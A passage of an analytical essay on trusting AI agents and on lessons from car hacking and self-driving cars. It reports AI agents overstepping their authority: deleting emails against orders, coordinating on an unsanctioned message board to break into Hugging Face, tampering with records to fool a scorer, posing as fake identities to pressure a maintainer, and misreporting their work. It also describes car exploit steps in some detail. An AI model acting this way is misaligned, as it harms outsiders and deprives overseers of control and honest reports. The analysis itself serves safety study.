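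Fixing one route to harm may make another worse. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist prompt injection.

### Where authority ends

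The permissions that the traveller gives her agent only by implication have vague limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can exceed them. In *action overreach*, the agent does something the task didn't call for, such as phoning the airport. In *data overreach*, it looks at data the task doesn't require, such as her bank activity when it is helping with a trip budget. Letting an agent pay with a card doesn't imply letting it study everything she buys, even though reading her bank statements changes nothing in the outside world and might improve the budget.

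*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) treats overstepping as harmful to the delegation itself, even if no further harm follows. It presents a benchmark built from 44 real cases. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the researchers expanded the cases into 286 tasks and ran four recent models in several configurations, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. The researchers chose situations that tempt agents to overstep, so these aren't rates for everyday use, but every task also offered an authorised way forward.

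In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions, than under malicious ones (23.5% versus 17.6%). An agent with perfect defences against attackers would therefore still overstep. The higher rate doesn't make overstepping under ordinary pressures more dangerous, since an attacker can choose the most damaging action.

More capable agents weren't more restrained either. SmarterArticles reports no correlation between how often a configuration finished its tasks and how often it overstepped. Giving models more time to reason had no reliable effect on overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more, and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant after correction.

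Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them, and continued after she told it to stop. The agent seems to have lost the rule from its working memory as it compressed her large inbox, which would make the deletions an error. But when she asked, the agent replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, so it is hard to tell whether the agent forgot the limit or disregarded it.

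### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of overstepping is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

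Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the instructions clearly allowed agents to exploit only the specified flaw. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through that flaw. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

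About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most apparently never came across the board, so their absence from the attack is little evidence of restraint. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined it.

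Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had already worked out their flags by a forbidden shortcut. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, and they were looking for data on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the attack gained them nothing.

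OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more. The two accounts overlap because many agents had both aims, and under both accounts, the agents were not trying to hurt Hugging Face.

The finding about motive needs some caution. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. Sol was also the model running about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their authority is more direct, because some said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

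### A breach, an accident and a broken instruction

For Hugging Face, this was a security breach. Outsiders ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A colleague who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Intent may affect liability, but it doesn't make a leaked password any less dangerous.

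For OpenAI it was a safety failure, since a system under its control had harmed other people. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents, which OpenAI was running, later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so OpenAI suffered a security breach too.

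The agents failed OpenAI's researchers in a different way. The researchers wanted to measure how well a model could exploit a particular flaw, but the agents tried to make forbidden solutions look permitted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions in at least 20% of the transcripts. In about 7%, agents successfully tested ways to fake a command or its result, though most of these tests were trivial. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people would have relied on the score. Researchers can use an honest report that an agent couldn't solve a task, but not a false success they have no way to recognise.

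This last failure doesn't depend on the break-in. If the agents had successfully faked their results without leaving their isolated machines, Hugging Face would have suffered no breach and OpenAI would have harmed no outsiders. But the researchers would still have had a false measure of a dangerous ability, from agents that had ignored their instructions. Neither "safety" nor "security", in the usual senses, describes that failure very well, but it plainly matters to whether anyone should rely on the agents.

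### The UK institute's tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar problem in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five, although most of the activity came from one agent following one line of attack.

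That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they hadn't escaped, but they had no authority to use that access to deceive strangers.

Overstepping also contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI had intended it for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so the concern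 applied to ordinary use as well as hacking tests.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. The traveller wants an agent that tries a second airline when the first one's website crashes, but the same persistence could lead it to send her passport to a hotel at two in the morning. It isn't publicly known how far Astra erred toward too much persistence. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify the evaluations or give the scores.

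### Were the tests to blame?

Many of these cases come from hacking tests with unusual conditions, and one could blame the test designers. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. In a later version of the test, it found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up and standing instructions could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

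The British case invites the same objection. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the testers. He also quotes AISI's technical report, which says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If an agent thinks it is in a simulation, it is mistaken about its situation rather than knowingly deceiving someone.

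TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at Forescout, argues that no instruction can compensate for weak infrastructure. If an agent has a route to a system, a prompt telling it to stay away won't necessarily keep it out. Forescout sells security products, but the point is sound and also applies to human staff.

These facts explain much of why the damage was so great, but they explain less well why agents went on after recognising that they had no permission. An impossible task is also a fair test of an agent, because users set impossible tasks without realising it. If Lisbon has no decent room left within the traveller's budget, she needs an agent that will tell her so, and her trust in the agent includes trusting how it will act in that situation.

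Impossible tasks can't fully explain overstepping either. AISI says some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended, and the authorisation benchmark always left a permitted route open. In the Hugging Face incident, a few agents under similar conditions to the rest saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and declined to join, so the conditions didn't force an agent to take part.

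OpenAI found fault with its own training as well as the test. The training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, and OpenAI now plans to train models to stop safely when a task is broken, distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

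The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence for the test-design reading, even though it is the company's own figure. It suggests that the same model can be far more dangerous in one set-up than in another, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI's customers face a similar risk. But the reduction also means that the model's restraint depends heavily on its set-up, and an agent that behaves well only in a particular set-up is a poor choice for anyone who can't tell which one they have.

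### Why good values are not enough

One response is to give agents better values, so that they wouldn't try to break into anything. The transcripts show why this might not be enough. In one exchange, an agent considered sending a researcher a polite email to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering. Judging by its handle, it was the same agent that had found Hugging Face credentials online and passed them to the group.

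Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one described this in its reasoning as altruistic. People usually admire such generosity in a colleague, but here it helped the agents keep working together on the attack.

One might reply that these agents simply had bad values, since no decent person would break into a company to pass a test. That seems right about the agent that acknowledged it was outside its scope but set that scruple aside, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did, which supports strengthening those concerns rather than concluding that values are insufficient.

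Other cases are harder to explain as weak values. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued, writing that authorisation had arrived. It apparently cared about having permission but was wrong about who could give it. Other agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Their aim was good, but nobody had authorised the destruction.

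An agent's values help it judge which outcome is best, but authority determines who gets to decide. An agent may correctly judge that the traveller would rather have the cheap room than keep her passport private, and still overstep its authority by making that decision for her. She also can't inspect its values, so when she wakes up and finds that it has shared her passport scan, she can't easily tell whether its judgement is excellent or terrible. If it reliably stays within limits she has set, she can plan around it without having to find out first.

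Respect for other people's decisions is itself a good value, so an agent with a complete set of good values would never overstep its authority. But this makes "good values" a much more demanding standard. The agent would have to know who may authorise what and respect those limits for days, even when colleagues are persuasive and it can't finish its task, and somebody would have to check that it does.

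Staying within authority isn't enough for trustworthiness either. The agents that refused to join the attack did so, but none of them told a person what was going on. Wijk and colleagues' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. Some saw no way to report the problem, and at least one thought that reporting wasn't its task. An employer would expect an employee who saw a burglary to report it, even if his job description didn't require it.

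An agent may lack good values or disobey, so some organisations enforce limits from outside it. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several US banks are restricting which systems their internal agents can reach, how long they may work and which credentials they hold. One source said banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined permissions and a record of whether a person had approved each action. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what it can do, which these controls are meant to close.

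The traveller could close part of that gap by keeping her passport scan in a file that opens only with her fingerprint. Then the agent can't send it while she sleeps, whatever its values and however good its reasons. The drawback is that someone else may take the room before she wakes.

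## What did the early dispute over hacking cars settle?

Between 2010 and 2015, carmakers and security researchers argued over the danger of car hacking. The researchers showed that attackers could take control of a car, but the carmakers doubted that anyone would realistically get the chance. The traveller who locks up her passport scan faces the same kind of danger, because she knows that her agent could send it but not how likely that is.

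By the time of the dispute, a car contained dozens of small computers. Some ran the engine and brakes, others the locks and radio, and they exchanged messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. Engineers planned for these computers to break, but had little reason to plan for a stranger reprogramming a working one to send false messages.

### Plugging into the car

Koscher and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, connected equipment to the internal network of a complete car and sent their own messages. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, write that this let the team falsify the speedometer reading, kill the engine and interfere with the brakes. The team could engage or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did with the pedal.

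Critics replied that an attacker would first have to get inside the car, and that anyone who could do so might as well cut the brake lines. The researchers later accepted this as fair, because their experiment had shown what an attacker could do once connected to the car's network but not how the attacker would connect to it.

### Getting in from outside

A year later, largely the same team looked for ways to hack a car without direct physical access to its network. For *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues bought a moderately priced sedan, a model that sold between 100,000 and 200,000 units that year. They extracted the software from its computers, searched it for flaws, and tried their attacks on the car. Every flaw they demonstrated gave them complete control of the car's systems. The table gives their rough ratings, with the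 2010 attack for comparison.

| Route into the car | Would the user notice? | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug a device into the car (2010) | Yes | Small | Low |
| Play a doctored song on a CD | Yes, the CD seems faulty | Medium | Medium to high |
| Infect the tool that mechanics plug into cars | No | Spreads by itself | Low |
| Infect a phone that the owner has paired with the car | No | Large | Low to medium |
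| Guess the car's Bluetooth PIN from nearby | No | Small | Low to medium |
| Telephone the car | No | Large | Medium to high |

The telephone attack was the most elaborate. The car had a built-in phone so that it could call for help after a crash, and this phone could carry data as audio tones. The researchers found that a message of more than 300 bytes would overflow the memory reserved for it and let them run their own program. Sending that much took about 14 seconds, but the car hung up on callers who had not proved their identity within 12. They then found that the identity check accepted certain wrong answers to about one challenge in 256. A laptop could therefore ring the car repeatedly until it passed the check, extend the time limit to 60 seconds, and ring again to deliver the attack. The attack also worked when they dialled from an office phone and played it into the mouthpiece from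 an iPod.

Once inside, they recorded conversations in the cabin and sent the recordings out over the internet. They also made two compromised cars, more than 1,000 miles apart, respond to the same command. (For safety, the command only made them chime.)

Almost all the flaws were at the boundaries between code written by different companies. The phone's modem software, which came from a supplier, handled messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code connecting it to the rest of the car was written for messages of no more than about 100 bytes. Each supplier tested its part against a specification, and Checkoway and colleagues learned that carmakers often could not see the suppliers' source code. A carmaker could therefore honestly report that every part had passed its tests and still sell a car with these flaws.

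### The Jeep

The argument continued after the paper on remote attacks. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek then controlled a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, including their steering, from inside the cars. Toyota answered that the industry's concern was hacking by remote wireless device, and added, "We believe our systems are robust and secure." Valasek and Miller write that carmakers had made this "such a point of pride" that they decided to attack an unaltered car remotely.

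They compared the designs of many models and picked a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The attack had four stages.

1. The Jeep's entertainment unit ran a messaging service that accepted commands without checking who had sent them. One of the commands ran any program the sender asked for.
2. They first reached this service over the car's Wi-Fi, which has a range of roughly 32 metres. Then they found that it also answered on Sprint's mobile network, and that any Sprint device in the country could contact it. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St. Louis.
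3. The chip they now controlled could not send messages to the brakes or steering. It could, however, install new software on a neighbouring chip that did send such messages, so they wrote a modified version for it.
4. They used the second chip to send messages to the rest of the car.

The result was serious but more limited than some headlines implied. Autoblog (2015) reported that hackers could commandeer the Jeep "from anywhere on the planet". According to the white paper, the most dangerous commands were intended for mechanics, and most of the car's computers ignore them above 5 to 10 miles per hour. The researchers could disable the brakes or take over the steering only at low speed.

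One of the Jeep's defences partly worked. When the researchers sent fake collision-prevention messages ordering the car to brake, the real system kept reporting that there was nothing to brake for. The Prius had acted on whichever message came more often, but the Jeep detected the contradiction and switched collision prevention off, which is a sensible response to a faulty part. Unlike a broken sensor, the researchers could stop the messages that contradicted theirs. They got past a similar check on the steering by using a mechanics' command to silence the real parking-assistance computer, so that only their own messages remained.

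Miller and Valasek reported the open messaging service to Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, in October 2014, and told the company in May 2015 that attackers could reach the service over the mobile network. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July. *Wired* published an account of the attack on 21 July, and three days later the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles and Sprint blocked the connection the attack had used. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the recall but doesn't prove it, since a patch already existed. A carmaker had recalled cars because of what an attacker could do to them, without waiting for an accident.

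### Why nobody could give the odds

Suppose a supplier runs 10,000 brake sensors for 1,000 hours each, and one fails. That is one failure in 10 million hours of use. If a car has two such sensors and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 100 trillion. An engineer can compare that figure with a target and decide whether a third sensor is worth its cost.

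The calculation works because the causes of failure don't respond to the engineer's decisions. Sensors wear out at the same rate whether or not anyone publishes an article about them. Attackers read articles, look for whatever the engineer left unprotected, and may all attack in the same week. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attack on a car outside research. Dividing zero attacks by millions of cars gives a rate of zero, but the rate would still have been zero the day before the first attack.

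The multiplication also fails. Every affected Jeep had the same flaw, and Valasek and Miller point out that an infected car could have searched for others and infected them. In *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* (Green), the computer security researcher Luca Arnaboldi illustrates the problem with a rock on a road. He can't calculate the probability that somebody will decide to put the rock there, but the car has to deal with it once somebody has.

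Researchers could estimate how many cars were exposed. Miller and Valasek scanned Sprint's network and found 2,695 vehicles that looked vulnerable, of which 21 were repeats. So few repeats suggested a much larger total, just as ecologists infer that a lake holds many more fish when few in a second catch are already marked. The estimate was between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles, only a fifth to a third of the number that Fiat Chrysler recalled. Even a perfect count would have shown how much damage an attacker could do, but not whether anybody would try.

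Insurers can price car theft because thousands of thieves with familiar motives and methods produce fairly steady totals. Checkoway and colleagues relied on this when they set aside mass sabotage by terrorists as "highly speculative" and considered theft and eavesdropping instead. They pictured a thief who compromises many cars, has each one report its model and location, and sells the results to other thieves. The threat is credible because the motive is old, but insurers could not have predicted from their tables how often thieves would use a method that nobody had tried.

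The contrast between faults and attacks is also less sharp for software than for sensors. Software doesn't wear out. A misplaced line of code causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, so testing a thousand copies reveals no more than testing one. Safety engineers had therefore already learned to handle some dangers without a failure rate, mostly by specifying how people must write and check the code. Carmakers who objected that nobody could state the odds of an attack had no such figure for their own software bugs either.

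### Deceiving the sensors

An attacker who can control what a car's computers measure may not need to break into them. Before the Jeep attack, researchers had shown how to send false tyre-pressure readings to a car by radio, which might be enough to make a driver pull over. Checkoway and colleagues did not consider satellite navigation a practical way into a car, because dedicated hardware processes the signal. That was reasonable when a person was driving, because a driver can look at the road if the map is wrong.

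A false signal may send an automated car that steers by its map off course, even if every part works and nobody has broken into its systems. Petit and Shladover (2015) warned about such deception in *Potential Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, when self-driving cars were still mostly prototypes. They considered false satellite signals and fake messages from other vehicles among the most serious threats, and argued that automated cars would need more redundancy than many people expected.

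The old objection about brake lines also applies to attacks on a car's cameras, since someone standing beside a road with a device for confusing them could drop a rock instead. That objection is a good one for a single attack on a single car. But a rock is obvious and a driver can report it, while a small sticker on a road sign looks like ordinary vandalism and may mislead every passing car that uses the same software.

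Green gives the hypothetical example of a speck of dust on a lens that makes a car read a 30 mph sign as 70. A second camera would probably be clean, so the car could notice that the two disagreed. Redundancy helps less against an attacker who alters the sign itself, because both cameras would see the same altered sign. A map of speed limits would be a better check, unless the attacker could also mislead the car about which road it was on. The travel agent has a similar weakness with hotel web pages, since comparing two pages is little use if the hotel wrote both.

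### Five questions for carmakers

I Am The Cavalry, a volunteer association concerned with computer security and public safety, sent an open letter to the heads of car companies on 8 August 2014, almost a year before the Jeep recall. In its Five Star Automotive Cyber Safety Program, the group asked each of them five questions.

- **Safety by design:** Has the company published a summary of how it develops software and tests it against attack?
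- **Third-party collaboration:** Does it have a published policy inviting outside researchers to report flaws?
- **Evidence capture:** Do its cars keep records that investigators can use and nobody can secretly alter?
- **Security updates:** Can it repair the software promptly and securely?
- **Segmentation and isolation:** Has it published how it separates critical systems, such as brakes, from the rest?

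The absence of known attacks supported the carmakers' side only if people would have known about an attack. I Am The Cavalry pointed out that those waiting for proof of hacking would never find it in cars that kept no suitable logs.

The question of separation arose before the Jeep hack and applied to it, because the Jeep's entertainment unit was connected to both of the car's internal networks. I Am The Cavalry wanted physical separation and called it the only way to ensure that a hacked stereo could never cause a crash. Checkoway and colleagues had thought this unworkable because useful features depend on the connections. For example, a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs data on the car's speed. They advised closing unnecessary openings and hardening the software. The Jeep hack gives some support to both positions. The car's partial separation, with one chip unable to send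 messages to the brakes, delayed the researchers but didn't stop them. A patch that made the car refuse incoming connections closed the route they had used.

The programme mentioned trust only in passing, in a request that carmakers treat researchers as allies who help "preserve safety and trust". But its method was largely about trust. Companies were to publish attestations, or formal statements of what they do, to give the public confidence. The association's petition adds that buyers could use the attestations to choose between cars, as they do with other safety features, according to I Am The Cavalry.

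The name recalls the stars that cars earn in crash tests, but a testing body awards those stars, while an attestation is the company's own account of itself. I Am The Cavalry asked for testing by people independent of those who wrote the code, but it allowed them to be employees from another branch of the company. A buyer could compare two carmakers' attestations and later hold a company accountable for a false claim, but she would have trouble telling which claims were true when she bought the car.

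### Separate standards for faults, limits and attacks

The industry eventually wrote separate standards for different causes of harm. The table applies them to the car that reads a 30 mph sign as 70 and to an AI travel agent that books the wrong month.

| Cause | Standard | The car | The travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something malfunctions | ISO 26262 | A failing chip corrupts the camera's image | A software crash loses the line of the email that gives the date |
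| Everything works as designed, but the design isn't good enough | ISO 21448 | Dust confuses software that had never met it | It reads "5/6" as 6 May |
| Someone attacks the system | ISO/SAE 21434 | An intruder sends a false speed limit over the car's network | A hidden line on a web page changes the date |

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, has engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where they could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent them. For the most serious hazards, it sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. It addresses software errors mainly by setting requirements for how the software is developed.

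ISO 21448 deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. Driver assistance made this urgent, because a camera that works perfectly may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Learned systems make many of their mistakes this way, and AI agents probably do too.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) replaces the missing probability with a rating of feasibility. Engineers can judge an attack by how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it would take, and by how long the attacker would need access. They combine this rating with the harm the attack could do. Checkoway and colleagues had done something similar informally when they rated each attack's effort and scale. Engineers can defend the rating with evidence, but it may become outdated, because once someone publishes a working attack, the next person needs far less expertise to repeat it.

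UN Regulation 155 gives these ideas legal force by making a vehicle's approval depend on the carmaker managing cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life. According to Green, the UN rules have been mandatory for new vehicles in tens of markets since July 2024. A compliant car can still have vulnerabilities. Contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own took over a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds in 2024, and revealed 49 previously unknown flaws in automotive systems over three days in 2025. Contestants had time to prepare, so 30 seconds is a poor measure of the effort involved.

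Altered road signs are hard to place in this division. A person who puts a sticker on a sign is an attacker, but he hasn't touched the car's electronics. The car fails because it can't cope with an odd-looking sign, and improving that is work for the people who deal with dust. Dividing harms by cause has made it easier to assign responsibility for most of them, but some could belong to either team.

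### Should safety and security be one discipline?

Arnaboldi thinks it is a mistake to separate safety from security. He tells Green that the division persists more from organisational habit than logic, because a hazard affects the car in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. He would assume that software will break and attacks will succeed, and build systems that keep working when they do. He has also contributed to a formal proof that a system stays dependable only if engineers develop its safety and security together.

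The Jeep is a good example of his point. Mechanics need a command that releases the pressure in the brakes, and the speed restriction on it is a reasonable protection against accidental use on a motorway. Someone thinking about attackers would also ask who else could send the command, and whether an intruder could forge the speed reading that makes the car accept it. The designers needed to consider both accidents and attacks before finalising the brakes.

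Much of what attackers want from a car has nothing to do with crashes. Checkoway and colleagues recorded conversations through a car's microphone and tracked where the car went, neither of which would injure anybody. If security became a branch of safety, a team short of time would have good reason to work on the brakes first and leave the microphone for later, whereas a separate security team would have to deal with the microphone.

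The two disciplines also need to work at different speeds. Safety engineers approve a fixed design after long testing, and any change to the braking software makes some of that evidence out of date. Security engineers may have to change the software within days of learning about a flaw. A single team could weigh the known flaw against the risk of a hurried repair, but it could also quietly favour whichever risk its managers were used to. With separate teams, someone at least has to argue each side.

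Combining the numbers from the safety and security analyses would be worse. A failure rate of one in 100 million hours can't be meaningfully added to an attack of "medium" feasibility, and a manager who wants a single score may treat the unknown part as zero. Keeping the analyses separate but giving both teams the same list of hazards avoids this. It also addresses most of Arnaboldi's complaint, which is mainly that safety and security teams don't talk to each other. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 moves toward this by requiring companies to maintain communication between the two.

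### What drivers had to go on

A Toyota owner who read in 2013 that her car's systems were "robust and secure" had no way to check. The academic experiments couldn't help her much, because the researchers had not said which car they used. (Valasek and Miller believe the first was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.) Knowing that a carmaker was honest would not have been enough either, because a company that couldn't read its suppliers' code might sincerely believe its car was secure without being able to examine it fully.

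Jeep owners were in much the same position after the recall. Miller and Valasek scanned a patched car and found that connections it had previously accepted were now blocked. An owner who installed the patch would have seen no change on her dashboard. She had good reason to believe in the repair only because two outsiders had tested it and published the results, and nothing about buying or driving the car would have led her to expect such a test.

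The dispute also assumed that the carmaker was on the driver's side. In the sedan that Checkoway and colleagues tested, the manufacturer's call centre could remotely retrieve information about the car and operate some of its functions. For remote diagnostics, it could connect in what the researchers call "stealth" mode, which gave the driver no sign that a call was in progress. The researchers studied the connection as a way for intruders to get in and did not accuse the company of misusing it. But even a perfect defence against intruders would have left the company's access unchanged, and the driver would have known no more about how the company used it.

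## What do self-driving cars teach about trusting AI agents?

The hacked cars had human drivers, but a passenger in a driverless taxi depends on software much as the traveller depends on her booking agent. She names a destination, the software works out the steps, and by the time she notices a mistake it may be too late to correct it. Driverless taxis have also left a long public record of crashes, investigations and opinion polls. In that record, people have often trusted the taxis either more or less than their safety justified.

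### What Cruise left out of its report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car then failed to detect that she was underneath it. It tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

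Nobody had attacked the car, and the government didn't report a broken part. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but the car couldn't recognise when doing so was dangerous. Carmakers would class this as a design that works as intended but isn't good enough.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In a video call with the agency the next morning, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but it never corrected the report, and a second report ten days after the crash left out the dragging again.

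California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The main grounds given in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*, the department said it had not received all the footage at first and had learned of the car's second movement from another agency. Cruise published a law firm's findings that Cruise staff had played the full video for officials, or tried to, but had not told them about the dragging.

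Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to hide it. NPR's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the law firm concluded Cruise's conduct fell short of concealment and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu's summary of the firm's report adds that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that said their car had caused the crash. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission carries more weight than the law firm's finding, which came from an investigation Cruise had arranged. But companies also settle charges to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what each employee intended.

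Cruise's omission would have mattered even if its cars had been twice as safe as human drivers, because regulators rely on companies' reports to decide whether cars may stay on the road. An incomplete report about one crash gives regulators a reason to doubt the reports about all the others. EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes the law firm as attributing the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound".

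### Tesla drivers who relied on the car too much

Tesla's driver-assistance system can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to NHTSA, drivers relied on it beyond its limits. Like Cruise before it lost people's trust, the system was trusted more than it deserved, even though Tesla had told drivers to keep watching.

A warning of that kind is hard to obey. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) observes that a driver who gets even a brief rest from driving will start doing something else. The car can therefore become more dangerous as its software improves. Suppose the software makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles, and an alert driver misses only 5% of them. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 200,000 miles. An update cuts the mistakes to four, but the driver, who now rarely sees one, begins reading messages and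 misses half. That leaves one uncorrected mistake every 50,000 miles, four times as many as before.

A test of the software alone would have shown this update to be an improvement. When a system needs human supervision, its safety depends on what the supervisor does, which depends partly on how the company describes and designs the system.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. It reports 271.3 million such miles in five US areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places and counts crashes regardless of fault.

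| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its cars would normally have had nine, the reduction would still be 84%.

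These are Waymo's own figures, and the company concedes that no comparison with human drivers is perfect. For one thing, its benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo has made a city's roads safer. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would rather know how it compares with a sober professional, and Waymo says no public data exist for taxi drivers. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers either without knowing how many miles people drive sober.

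Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. If police records contain only the other 68%, the human rate without this adjustment would be about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's rate would then be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage.

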